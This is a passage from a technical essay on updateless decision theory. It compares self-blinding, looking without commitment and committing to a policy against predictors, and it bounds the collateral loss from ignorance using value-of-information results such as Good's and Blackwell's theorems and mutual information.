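The additive formula assumes that the predictor responds to the predicted decision alone. Suppose the predictor in the coin case instead pays on heads only if it expects the agent to share on both sides. Refusing on heads now forfeits the payment, so sharing only on tails is worth −$20 instead of $30. The best policy is now to share on both sides, which is worth $10. A blind agent can do that too, so blinding no longer causes a direct loss.

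A predictor that reads the whole policy can make the payoffs depend on it in any way. If it can foresee what the agent would do in four situations, with two possible actions in each, it can set a different payoff for each of the 16 combinations. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes a hypothetical extreme in which the environment rewards one complete policy and punishes every departure from it, so no action there passes the test.

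An agent that considers its actions one at a time can also end up with a lower payoff than it could have had when payoffs depend on combinations of actions. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, hears that this is its second try and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red on the other try, pressing green on this one would lower its payoff from $5 to nothing, so it may stick with red and never get the $10.

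Wei Dai's original updateless theory allowed this mistake because it chose each action separately. His revised version chooses the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using the original version won't want to modify itself, but they have to assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. They find this unsatisfying because the assumption rules out the traps that the agent would have to avoid. These traps don't arise when payoffs add up, since the best separate actions then make up the best policy.

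An action can also reveal what the agent knows. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives an example from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to catch them. The researcher Scott Garrabrant always refuses to say which team he is on. If he answered only as a villager, his silence as a werewolf would give him away, and a lie might too if the other players were good at spotting lies, so he has to refuse in both cases. He can still use his knowledge of his role when the players vote, so he doesn't need to forget it.

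The $2 bet could similarly reveal that the agent looks at the coin. Suppose the predictor in the coin case can't foresee the agent's actions directly and has to infer them from the agent's betting record. If the agent has always bet on the right side, the predictor can tell that it looks, and may conclude that it would refuse to share on tails. The agent then loses the payment even though it would have shared.

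Decisions can interfere with each other even when the predictor ignores the side decisions. Suppose the agent has exactly $40, must put down its $2 stake before it shares, and collects any winnings later. If it bets when the coin lands tails, it has only $38 left and can't share. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing on heads, so the agent gives up a policy worth $30 for a bet that wins $2 half the time. On heads it doesn't need the $40, so it can bet safely. Its best policy is to share only on tails and bet only on heads, which is worth $31. Decisions that compete for time or attention could cause the same problem.

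### What a wrong call costs

An agent may not know whether the predictor takes a side decision into account. Suppose there is a probability p that the predictor in the coin case reads the $2 bet, meaning that it foresees whether the agent will bet by the coin and withholds the payment if so. The payment is $100 on heads, or $50 on average. Betting by the coin rather than naming a side in advance therefore changes the agent's expected payoff by

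2 − 50p.

This is positive only if p is below 2/50, or 4%. In general, an agent should condition when the chance of being read is less than the gain from conditioning divided by the loss from being read.

| Chance that the predictor reads the bet | Expected gain from betting by the coin |
|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 |
| 1% | $1.50 |
| 4% | $0.00 |
| 10% | −$3.00 |

If the predictor reads the bet, an agent that uses the coin ends up $48 worse off than if it had named a side in advance. If the predictor doesn't read the bet, an agent that names a side in advance misses out on only $2. So an agent with little to gain from using the information should first be fairly sure that using it is harmless.

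The agent may also benefit from learning more about the predictor. At p = 3%, betting by the coin gains $0.50 on average. If the agent could learn before committing whether the predictor reads the bet, it would bet by the coin only when that was safe, and would gain $1.94 on average (97% of $2). Learning this is therefore worth up to $1.44 to the agent.

An agent that blinds itself treats using the information as dangerous in every decision. This is right for the $2 bet if p is above 4%. But the agent treats its action on heads the same way, even though the predictor isn't reading anything there and the mistake costs $20. It does the same in every other decision where knowing the coin's result would have helped, including any where that knowledge is worth more than the predictor's payment.

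### Yudkowsky and Soto on learning freely

The 4% rule is useful only to an agent with a reasonable estimate of p. Soto and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about where such estimates come from.

Yudkowsky claims that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because he takes learning to mean responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. On this view, an agent that learns this way can't be hurt by what it learns, because it stays coordinated with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. He adds that anyone who punished it just for knowing something would make themselves worse off.

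Soto accepts this account and concedes that he may have caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared of information. But he objects that they must still choose in advance whether to let their actions depend on a given fact. Doing so can help them respond better in some situations, but others may exploit it. He argues that no rule can settle this choice independently of the agent's prior beliefs.

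For example, one agent facing the $2 bet might think there is a 1% chance that the predictor reads the bet, while another thinks there is a 10% chance. Both apply the 4% rule correctly, but the first uses the coin and the second doesn't. At most one of them has made the right call, and they can't work out which from the rule. A more sophisticated rule couldn't be right in every case either, because for any way of sorting decisions into harmless and dangerous, one can imagine a predictor that rewards agents for sorting them differently.

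A wrong decision can do great harm when several agents commit based on early guesses. In *The Commitment Races problem*, for example, two drivers heading for a collision each throw out the steering wheel before learning that the other has done so. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs to a gambler who always makes the bet with the highest expected winnings, and who may go broke while more cautious bettors stay in the game. He also notes that an agent that keeps adjusting to others may lose most of what it has to exploiters, so he doesn't claim to know which kind of agent would last longer.

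None of this is a reason to prefer blinding, because an agent that blinds itself must also decide in advance, from the same beliefs, which facts to avoid. Deciding once for each fact, rather than once for each use of it, is simpler but makes mistakes harder to correct.

Soto's own example is a form of *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle much like the coin case. In the ordinary version, someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid him on heads. Committing to pay has an expected value of $450, which is half of $1,000 minus half of $100. Soto replaces the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, which an agent could work out just by thinking. An agent that might face this bet has a reason not to compute the digit, but it could also need the digit for something else.

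In a footnote, Soto describes two ways around the difficulty for an agent that knows which situations it will face. If it expects to need the digit only on a quiz show, it can commit to computing it there and forgetting it right afterwards. If it expects to face only this one bet, it can commit to paying and use the digit freely everywhere else. The second plan is the sorting described above. Soto worries that agents usually don't know which situations they will face or how a given fact will help in them, and may not even know which facts they could learn.

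### Marking information and walling it off

A commenter on Soto's post thought that good design could solve the problem. The commenter argued that, at worst, an informed agent can do whatever it would have done if it were ignorant, so information should never hurt it. The commenter suggested marking a piece of information as "ignore this in this situation", or doing the thinking in a walled-off process that would pass on only conclusions that are true and useful in the situation at hand.

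Soto answers that both designs face the same dilemma. If the agent uses all of its information to decide what to ignore, its behavior already depends on that information, and others can exploit this. If it doesn't, it has fixed its policy in advance.

Suppose the agent in the coin case sees tails and then considers marking the coin as something to ignore. Ignoring it would lead the agent to share, which would now cost $40 and bring in nothing, so the agent leaves the coin unmarked and refuses. A walled-off process has the same problem. Knowing that the coin landed tails would save the agent $40, so the process should pass that on, judged by what is useful in the current situation. Reporting only heads wouldn't help, because the agent could infer tails from the lack of a report. Either design works if the agent fixes the rule for marking or reporting before the prediction, but then the rule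 functions as a commitment.

The commenter replied that an agent can learn from its reluctance to observe something. If it calculates that the observation would make it worse off, the calculation must include at least one case in which it would misuse the observation, and it can commit to acting differently in that case. This seems a good way to find the points where information is dangerous. In the coin case, it would lead the agent to its refusal on tails. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can commit to using information wherever its prior favors doing so. He replies that the agent still has to decide this in advance and can still get it wrong, though he allows that these methods might work well enough for agents with particular beliefs, such as ours.

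Another commenter proposed sorting by the type of fact. An agent would always use what it learns by calculation, such as a digit of pi, but would follow its earlier policy for what it learns by observation, such as how a coin landed. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objects that there is no sharp line between the two types of fact, and that even if there were, other agents might not accept the rule. The commenter accepts that an agent following the rule would lose money in the pi version of the bet, but considers such bets too rare to matter much. Soto's point about prior beliefs still applies, because this is a judgment about which predictors the agent is likely to meet, but the judgment may well be sensible.

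### Let an early reasoner choose the policy

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, had already proposed a more precise method. It uses a *logical inductor*, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. Normally it would run for the full time available, n steps, and then choose an action. In Demski's method it stops much earlier, after f(n) steps, and chooses a policy for using whatever it will believe at the end:

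policy = the p in Π with the highest early estimate of E(U | policy = p)

action = policy(late beliefs).

Here U is the agent's utility, and each policy is a program that takes the late beliefs and returns an action. If f(n) is log₂(n), a reasoner that will run for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20 steps. The late beliefs can affect the action, but only in the way the early reasoner chose.

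In the pi version of counterfactual mugging, this agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps. The early reasoner doesn't know the digit, so it gives weight to both possibilities and finds that paying is worth more. The agent may already know the digit by the time it has to pay.

Demski's method also handles a Newcomb problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. Such an agent can work out what the predictor put in the opaque box, and is then tempted to take both boxes. An agent using policy selection chooses to take one box before it does this calculation. The agent gains from this if it chooses early enough for the slower predictor to work out its choice.

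The hard part is choosing f. If the early reasoner runs for too long, it may learn the fact it was supposed not to know. If it stops too soon, its beliefs are too poor for it to choose a sensible policy. A slower-growing f protects the agent in more cases, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski admits that the method gives no guidance on choosing f. He calls the method "a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of.

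Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent could look for such bets at the very start, or just commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to recognize such bets. He accepted that ignoring the coin solves that one problem, but said that not all information can be sorted neatly into what to ignore and what to use, and that it is better to ask how one wants to respond to each piece. The coin case supports his point, since an agent that ignores the coin when deciding whether to share gives up $20.

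Richard Ngo proposed adding another level, so that an even earlier reasoner, stopped after f(f(n)) steps, would decide how the early reasoner chooses the policy. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something similar. Extra levels protect better against learning the wrong thing too soon, but they also give more control to a reasoner that knows very little. Soto thinks the problem has no fully general solution, because an agent would already have to know which information it wanted to use. Demski's answer to Ngo was to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent's policy should not depend on.

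Soto also favors letting the early reasoner keep learning, but much more slowly than the late one. Its policy would then stay in force for a long time, though the early reasoner could eventually replace a bad policy and so limit the damage. However, the agent may eventually stop paying in bets like counterfactual mugging if the early reasoner learns enough to change the policy.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later post in the series on computing updateless policies, treats the timing as a question of which of the agent's past selves should decide. It recommends the most recent one that could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen the outcome. In the coin case, this is roughly the agent just before the toss. A later self already knows the result and no longer cares what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. A much earlier self would have preferred to leave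 the decision until it knew more.

The agent needn't always follow that past self's wishes. If sharing on tails unexpectedly turned out to cost $40,000 instead of $40, the agent could refuse, because its past self agreed to the plan with much smaller stakes in mind. The post's author is "still sorta confused" about how to divide decisions between past and future selves in general, and notes that waiting isn't always best, because some opponents can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't foresee what it will decide later. Against them, the agent may have to commit early, while its beliefs are still crude.

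## Add up the loss over decisions that share one observation

An agent that blinds itself gains the same amount in the predicted decision no matter how many side decisions it makes while blind, but each side decision can add to its loss. With enough of them, the agent does worse than it would by looking without any protection.

### The loss as a sum

Suppose that the predictor ignores the side decisions, that payoffs add up, and that the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is. Compared with the best commitment, which uses the observation in every side decision, blinding then costs the agent the direct loss, D, plus the value of the observation in each side decision:

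loss = D + Σ over i of VoIᵢ.

The *collateral loss* is the sum of the VoIᵢ, or how much the agent loses in the side decisions by blinding itself. By Good's theorem, no VoIᵢ is negative, so adding another such decision can't reduce the total.

De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate one. The separate problem has its own action, and its payoff is added to that of the second problem. The value of information in the combined problem is then the sum of its values in the two parts.

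The choice between blinding and looking unbound depends on a different comparison. Let G be what blinding gains in the predicted decision compared with looking unbound. Blinding is better overall only if G is larger than the collateral loss. If the observation is worth v in each of n side decisions, that means

n < G / v.

The right-hand side is the *break-even number* of side decisions. It depends on the gain from blinding and not on the direct loss, because an agent that looks at the observation without committing to a policy doesn't get the benefits of commitment either.

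### Many bets on one coin

In the coin case, G is $10, because an evidential agent earns $10 by sharing without looking at the coin and nothing by looking without first committing to a policy. Suppose a bookmaker offers n side bets on the same toss, each paying $4 if the agent names the side that came up and nothing otherwise. The agent places all the bets before it learns any result or receives any money, and the predictor ignores them.

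A blind agent is right half the time and earns $2 per bet on average, while an agent that has seen the coin earns $4, so v is $2. This gives

looking unbound = 4n

self-blinding = 10 + 2n

commitment = 30 + 4n.

Blinding therefore costs 20 + 2n compared with the best commitment. It beats looking unbound only if there are fewer than five bets.

| Side bets | Looking unbound | Self-blinding | Commitment | Loss from blinding | Most worth paying to commit |
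|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12 | $16 | $42 | $26 | $26 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| 10 | $40 | $30 | $70 | $50 | $30 |
| 100 | $400 | $210 | $430 | $220 | $30 |

An agent that would otherwise blind itself should pay at most this loss for a means of committing. Health economists interpret the value of information the same way. *The Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information of Three Influenza Vaccination Dosing Strategies* treats the expected cost of uncertainty as the most a health system should pay to reduce it.

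With more than five bets, though, an agent that can't commit should look at the observation instead of blinding itself. Commitment would then gain it only $30, the difference between 30 + 4n and 4n, which is why the last column stops rising. An agent with 100 side bets that blinds itself out of habit loses $220, but it could recover $190 of this just by looking.

A causal agent's break-even number is zero, because blinding gains it nothing in the predicted decision and costs it $2 per bet.

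The loss shrinks relative to the agent's earnings as the number of side bets grows. The committed agent earns three times as much as the blind one with no side bets, but only about twice as much with 100. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest factor by which information can raise a lone decision maker's earnings, for any non-negative payoffs. In one of their examples, a buyer thinks a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected earnings.

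The same limit holds for any single bet on the coin. An informed agent earns part of its money from its action on heads and the rest from its action on tails. A blind agent can keep the larger part by always taking that action, so it gets at least half of what the informed agent earns. The $4 bets reach this limit. In the predicted decision, the loss can exceed the limit because the predictor responds to the policy and sharing can lose money.

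### How the break-even number varies

The break-even number is very different in Optional Newcomb, where G is $979,000. Suppose a bookmaker who predicts nothing also offers $4 for saying correctly whether the opaque box is full. An agent that doesn't look takes one box, so it is already 99% sure the box is full. It can say "full" and earn $3.96 on average, so looking would add only four cents. It would take more than 24 million such bets to make blinding worse than looking unbound.

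The low cost per bet matters as much as the large gain. In the coin case, a blind agent has no idea which way the coin landed, and no other fact with two possible values could leave it less certain. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the agent could always bet on heads, and each bet would cost it 40 cents instead of $2. (The predicted decision would change too, since heads is when the predictor pays.)

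The break-even number also depends on the predictor's accuracy. Let α again be the probability that the predictor is right about what the agent would do on tails. The side bets add the same amounts as before:

looking unbound = 50(1 − α) + 4n

sharing blind = 50α − 40 + 2n

commitment = 50α − 20 + 4n.

Looking now earns something in the predicted decision because the predictor sometimes pays an agent that would have refused. Each percentage point of accuracy that the predictor loses takes 50 cents from an agent that shares blind and gives 50 cents to one that looks. The gain from blinding therefore falls by $1 and the break-even number by half a bet. Blinding beats looking only when

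n < 50α − 45.

Only the last column of the table includes the side bets. In the blinding column, the agent shares or refuses, whichever is better.

| Predictor's accuracy | Looking unbound | Self-blinding | Commitment | Blinding beats looking if n is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $10 | $30 | 5 |
| 95% | $2.50 | $7.50 | $27.50 | 2.5 |
| 92% | $4 | $6 | $26 | 1 |
| 90% | $5 | $5 | $25 | Never |
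| 80% | $10 | $10 | $20 | Never |
| 70% | $15 | $15 | $15 | Never |

At 95%, three side bets are enough to make looking without a commitment better than blinding, with earnings of $14.50 against $13.50. An agent committed to a policy would earn $39.50. At 90% or below, blinding gains the agent nothing in the predicted decision and still costs it $2 on every bet.

How accurate real predictors would be is an open question. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no consensus on the figure for Newcomb's problem and leaves out perfect predictors because its author doesn't see how one could exist. It cites an argument by the philosophers Ahmed and Price that assumes 95% reliability, and notes that 51% would work just as well. That is true in Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the sure money, so evidential theory favors one box as soon as the predictor is right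 more than 50.05% of the time. In the coin case, sharing blind costs $40 for an average gain of at most $50, so 95% is barely high enough and 51% is far too low.

The relevant accuracy is the predictor's accuracy about this particular agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that someone facing a predictor with a 90% record may suspect that they are among the 10% it gets wrong, which is much harder to believe if the record is 99.99%. In the coin case, an agent that faces a predictor with a 95% record, but thinks the predictor is only 92% accurate about it, should stop blinding itself once there is more than one side bet.

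### Which decisions to count

An agent should count only the decisions in which the observation could change its best action. In any other decision, it loses nothing by not seeing the observation. If Red Rum's tipster could only move the bettor's estimate of the horse's chance from 55% to 52% or 58%, and the bettor would back the horse either way, the tip would be informative but worthless. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the same point about signals in general, that a signal can change the agent's beliefs and still have no value in a particular decision.

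This can shorten the list a good deal. Of 100 decisions related to the coin, perhaps only four would change if the agent knew how it landed. If knowing is worth $2 in each of those four, the collateral loss is $8, and the agent still does better by blinding itself than by looking without a binding policy.

The value of information also depends on the options within each decision. According to De Lara, adding a separate decision never makes information less valuable, but adding options to an existing decision has no predictable effect. If the agent can choose a certain $3 instead of one of the $4 bets, a blind agent takes the $3, an informed agent still earns $4, and the value of seeing the coin drops from $2 to $1. If the extra option instead wins $9 on heads and loses $9 on tails, a blind agent ignores it. An informed agent takes it on heads and earns $6.50 on average, so the value of seeing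 the coin rises to $4.50. An agent that estimates its loss only from the number of decisions will miss both effects.

### Other sources of the same fact

So far the blind agent has had no other way to learn about the coin. If it will also have another signal, its loss in a side decision is only the value the observation adds to that signal. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines this *marginal value* as the value of having both signals minus the value of having just the other one.

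Suppose a friend who saw the coin tells the agent how it landed and is right 75% of the time. Betting on the friend's report earns $3 on average, so seeing the coin would add $1 instead of $2. If the friend reports after the agent has shared but before the side bets, the total loss falls from 20 + 2n to 20 + n, and blinding beats looking without a commitment for up to ten bets instead of five.

If the friend says "tails" before the agent decides whether to share, the agent puts the chance of heads at 25%. Sharing would then bring in at most $25 on average and cost $40, so the agent refuses. The predictor can foresee this refusal, so much of the protection from blinding is lost. A second source that reduces the loss from blinding in the side decisions can therefore make blinding ineffective in the predicted decision, unless the agent also blinds itself to that source there.

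Extra sources don't always help. Suppose a second friend, just as unreliable, reports independently of the first. The agent can be 90% sure if the friends agree, but only 50% sure if they disagree. Neither case gives it a reason to bet against the first friend, so it is still right 75% of the time and still earns $3. A third friend of the same kind lets the agent follow the majority, which is right about 84% of the time and earns about $3.38. For an agent that has heard one friend, hearing one more is worth nothing, but hearing two more is worth about 38 cents.

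*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows that one source can lower the value of another only if something it could reveal would, by itself, change the agent's action. A source that could not change the action may still raise the other's value. The proofs, which were checked by computer, cover decisions with finitely many actions.

Their example has three possible states, three actions and two imperfect tests. The value of each test depends on what the agent believed beforehand:

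- An agent that is fairly sure of one state takes a safe action whatever the first test shows, so that test is worth nothing on its own. The second test is worth about 6.8 cents without the first and 8.5 cents after it, if payoffs are in dollars.
- An agent torn equally between the other two states would pay $2.50 for either test. Once it has one of them, the other is worth only about 9 cents.

An agent that might hide several facts therefore can't work out the cost of hiding each one separately. In the second case, hiding either test costs almost nothing if the other is still available, but hiding both costs about $2.59. An agent that considered each test separately, assuming it would still have the other, would estimate the cost of hiding both at about 19 cents. In the first case, hiding the apparently useless test costs 1.7 cents because that test would have made the other one more useful.

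### Decisions that affect one another

The sum is also wrong if the payoff of one side decision depends on the outcome of another. Suppose the bookmaker takes ten bets on the coin but will pay out no more than $12 in all. An informed agent wins $12. A blind agent can bet five times on heads and five times on tails, be right five times however the coin landed, and also win $12. Seeing the coin is worth nothing across the ten bets, although it would be worth $2 in each bet alone, so the loss from blinding is just the $20 direct loss.

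Some other payoffs make the total loss larger than the sum of the losses from separate bets. Suppose an agent bets $1 on a single slip of questions about a coin flip. The bookmaker doubles the money for each correct answer but keeps everything if any answer is wrong. With one question, an agent that sees the coin gets $2 and a blind one gets $1 on average, so seeing the coin is worth $1. With ten questions about the same coin, an agent that sees it gets $1,024. A blind agent answers "heads" ten times and gets $1,024 half the time, or $512 on average. Seeing the coin is then worth $512, compared with $10 for ten separate $1 bets.

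In both examples, the agent has to value the linked decisions as a group. Its loss is the most it could earn from the group with the observation minus the most it could earn without it. The agent can still add up the losses from groups that don't affect one another, so an agent with 100 side decisions may only have to value a few of them together.

Berker and colleagues prove that for long chains of linked decisions, computing their largest factor, the one that holds for all nonnegative payoffs, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The computation is manageable if the decision maker can't tell apart only a few situations at a time. It is hard because it has to cover every possible set of payoffs, so an agent that knows its own payoffs has an easier problem.

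### When results give the coin away

The $2 cost per bet assumes that the agent doesn't learn the hidden information until it has placed every bet. But the result of an earlier bet can reveal it. For example, an agent that bets on heads and wins knows that the coin landed heads.

Learning how the coin landed helps the agent if the predicted decision is already over. If the agent shares blind and the predictor then pays at once, the agent can infer heads if it receives $100 and tails if it doesn't. It can then win every later bet, so it has no collateral loss and loses only the direct $20. If the predictor pays late but the bookmaker announces the result after each bet, the agent is blind only for the first bet and loses $22, whether there are two bets or 200.

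The order of events can also hurt the agent. If it makes a bet and hears the result before deciding whether to share, it no longer benefits from being blind. It earns $2 on the first bet, refuses to share, and wins the remaining bets, for a total of 4n − 2 dollars. It would have earned 4n dollars by looking at the start.

To avoid this, a blind agent would have to hide its results as well. It could ask the bookmaker to hold its winnings, and avoid checking its balance or hearing from anyone who knows how it did. If it can't arrange this, it has to turn down every bet that comes before the predicted decision. It then earns $4 less per bet than a committed agent, because it gives up even the $2 it could have earned by guessing. If all n bets come first, the blind agent earns only the $10 from sharing, and it does better than an agent that looks without committing only if n is below 2.5.

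Hiding results may also keep the agent from learning other things. An agent that never hears how its bets turned out can't discover that the bookmaker is cheating. The formula leaves out this loss unless the agent includes its decisions about whether to keep using the bookmaker.

### Decisions the agent does not yet foresee

An agent often has to choose whether to blind itself before it knows which side decisions it will face. If payoffs add across decisions, it can still estimate its loss by multiplying the number of side decisions it expects by the average value of the observation in each.

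Medical researchers do this when they estimate what a study is worth. In *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, Meltzer, Hoomans and Chung (2011) start with the value of the findings for one patient and multiply it by the expected number of new patients each year. They then reduce the result to account for doctors who won't act on the findings, the chance that better treatments will make the findings obsolete, and the lower weight given to later benefits.

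For a blind agent, the corresponding formula is

expected collateral loss = Σ over t of [ βₜ × Nₜ × wₜ × dₜ × v ].

Here Nₜ is the number of side decisions the agent expects in period t, wₜ is the share of them in which it would have used the observation, dₜ is the probability that the observation still matters by then, and βₜ is the weight the agent gives to payoffs in that period.

Small amounts per decision can add up to a large total. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* puts the number of eligible patients in the Netherlands at 53,140 in 2020, rising to 61,019 in 2024, and discounts later years at 4%. If 2020 is not discounted, one euro of value per patient comes to about €263,000 over the five years.

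In the coin case, suppose the agent will stay blind for five years and expects four $4 bets a year. Each year there is a 20% chance that bookmakers lose interest in the coin for good, and the agent discounts later payoffs at 4% a year. The 20 bets then count as about 12.7 bets, which lowers the expected collateral loss from $40 to about $25, still well above the $10 that blinding gains. If the agent had to stay blind for only the first year, the collateral loss would be $8 and blinding would beat looking unbound.

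Meltzer and colleagues report that analysts routinely ignore both imperfect use and obsolescence, which makes research look more valuable than it is. Some allow for obsolescence by counting only the first five or ten years, generally with little or no justification. An agent that ignored imperfect use and obsolescence would overestimate what it loses by blinding itself and might stop doing so too soon.

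Using the expected number of side bets can lead to a choice that the agent will probably regret. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no side bets and a 10% chance of 100. The expected number is ten, so the agent should look unbound, which earns $40 on average, compared with $30 for blinding itself. But 90% of the time there will be no bets, and the agent would have earned $10 more blind. If it could find out about the bets before deciding whether to look, it would blind itself only when there were none and earn $49 on average.

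Multiplying the averages also works only if the number of decisions is unrelated to how much each is worth. If busy years bring more and bigger bets, the product of the averages is too low, and the agent should estimate the total separately for each kind of year. The agent may also learn something from the fact that a decision has arisen. If bookmakers offer bets only after the coin lands heads, the agent can infer the result from the first offer, so an agent that wants to stay blind has to avoid hearing about the offers.

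## Bound the loss when the decisions cannot be listed

To add up the loss from blinding, an agent has to know its side decisions, or at least estimate how many there will be and what the observation is worth in each. Without these estimates, it can still use the observation itself to work out an upper limit on the loss.

### Less information never helps in a side decision

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking in one decision at a time. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell compared any two sources of information across all decisions. He called source A more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, an agent with A can match any expected results it could get with B.

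Blackwell's theorem replaces checking every decision problem with a single test. A is more informative than B exactly when someone with only A's reports could imitate B's by adding noise, in which case B is called a *garbling* of A. Suppose one friend reports the coin correctly 90% of the time and another 75% of the time. If the agent reverses a random 18.75% of the better friend's reports, the resulting reports are right 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 75% of the time. The worse friend's report is therefore a garbling of the better friend's, so the better friend is at least as useful for any decision.

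One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because an agent with A can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with B. The other half, that A does at least as well as B in every decision only if B is a garbling of A, took longer. In 1951 Blackwell proved it only for the case where the unknown fact has two possible values. Sherman and Stein extended it to any source with finitely many possible reports, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* is geometric. If B isn't a garbling of A, B allows some pattern of behavior outside the set A allows. A plane then separates that pattern from the set, and its coefficients give the payoffs of a decision in which B does better.

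A blind agent in effect has a source that always gives the same report. Anyone can imitate this source by ignoring o, so it is a garbling of every observation. Blackwell's theorem therefore implies, as Good's does, that blinding can't gain anything in a side decision. It also implies that blurring an observation can't gain anything there.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, however, that the order is only partial, so it doesn't rank every pair of sources. Suppose a witness always says "heads" when the coin lands heads, but says "tails" only half the time when it lands tails. The witness is right 75% of the time, like the worse friend. If a bet wins $4 on tails and loses $20 on heads, the witness is worth $1 and the friend is worth nothing, because only the witness can make the agent sure of tails. If the bet instead wins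 $4 on heads and loses $10 on tails, the friend is worth 25 cents and the witness is worth nothing. An agent that has to give up one of the two can't choose well without some idea of which bets it will be offered.

### Mutual information

A limit on the size of the loss requires a measure of how much the observation reveals. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an agent is about some fact Z:

H(Z) = −Σ over z of [ P(z) × ln P(z) ].

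Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which equals one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.325 nats.

The *mutual information* between Z and o is the average amount by which learning o lowers the entropy of Z:

I(Z; o) = H(Z) − Σ over o of [ P(o) × H(Z | o) ].

Here Z is whatever matters for the decision. In a bet on the coin, Z is how the coin landed. Seeing the coin removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. A report that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty and so provides 0.368. An observation unrelated to Z provides none. Barron and Cover's *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* interprets mutual information, measured in bits, as how much shorter a description of Z can be, on average, for someone who already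 knows o.

### A ceiling for a single decision

Suppose the payoffs in a decision span a range R. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that

value of information ≤ R × √(I / 2),

with I in nats. The proof starts from how far the observation moves the agent's beliefs. Let δ be the largest change in the probability of any event, which mathematicians call the *total variation distance* between the old and new beliefs. A change of δ can't alter any action's expected payoff by more than R × δ, so it can't alter the payoff of the best action by more than that either. The value of information is therefore at most R times the average δ.

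The rest of the proof bounds the average δ using mutual information. The *relative entropy* D of the new beliefs from the old is the sum of P(z | o) × ln[P(z | o) / P(z)] over all values of z. Pinsker's inequality gives δ ≤ √(D / 2). The average of D over all observations is the mutual information. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the ceiling follows.

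For a $4 side bet on the coin, R is 4, and the ceiling is fairly close to the true value.

| Chance that the observation is right | Mutual information in nats | Ceiling | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | $2.35 | $2.00 |
| 90% | 0.368 | $1.72 | $1.60 |
| 75% | 0.131 | $1.02 | $1.00 |
| 60% | 0.020 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

In this bet, the whole gap comes from Pinsker's inequality. Seeing the coin moves the probability of heads from 50% to either 0% or 100%, so δ is 0.5 and R × δ is exactly $2. An agent that can calculate δ directly should do that instead.

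The ceiling is much looser when the agent is already nearly sure of the answer. In Optional Newcomb, a blind agent is 99% sure that the box is full, so the ceiling for a $4 bet on it is 67 cents, although looking adds only four. A cruder argument does better here. A blind agent can always act as if it had seen the likeliest value of o. This costs it at most R, and only when o has some other value, so

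value of information ≤ R × (1 − probability of the likeliest observation).

This ceiling is exact for both the box, where it gives $4 × 0.01, or four cents, and the coin, where it gives half of R. Mutual information is more useful when o is only loosely related to what matters. A friend who is right 90% of the time says "heads" and "tails" equally often, so the cruder ceiling is still $2, while mutual information gives $1.72.

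In both formulas, the agent can leave out any payment that doesn't depend on its action. If it receives $1,000 on heads however it bets, its payoffs span $1,004, but the extra money doesn't make seeing the coin more valuable. R can therefore be the most the agent could lose by choosing a wrong action at any single value of Z.

In the coin case, blinding gains an evidential agent $10 in the predicted decision compared with looking unbound. Suppose payoffs add up and the predictor ignores the side decisions. If the ranges of all the side decisions that might depend on the coin total less than $20, seeing the coin is worth less than $10 in them, so the agent should prefer blinding to looking unbound. It doesn't need to know what the decisions are. (Five $4 bets have a total range of $20, which matches the break-even number found by counting bets.)

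If the ranges total more than $20, the agent can't conclude that it should look. Its decisions may hardly depend on the coin, and Tuisov shows that a lot of information can be worth very little. Suppose a wrong guess about a fair coin costs 10 cents, and a wrong guess about whether a pipe has burst, which has a 10% chance, costs $4. Learning about the coin provides one bit and is worth 5 cents, while learning about the pipe provides less than half a bit but is worth 40 cents. If an agent has to hide one of these facts and picks the one that provides less information, it will lose eight times as much as it needed to.

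### When the side decisions depend on different facts

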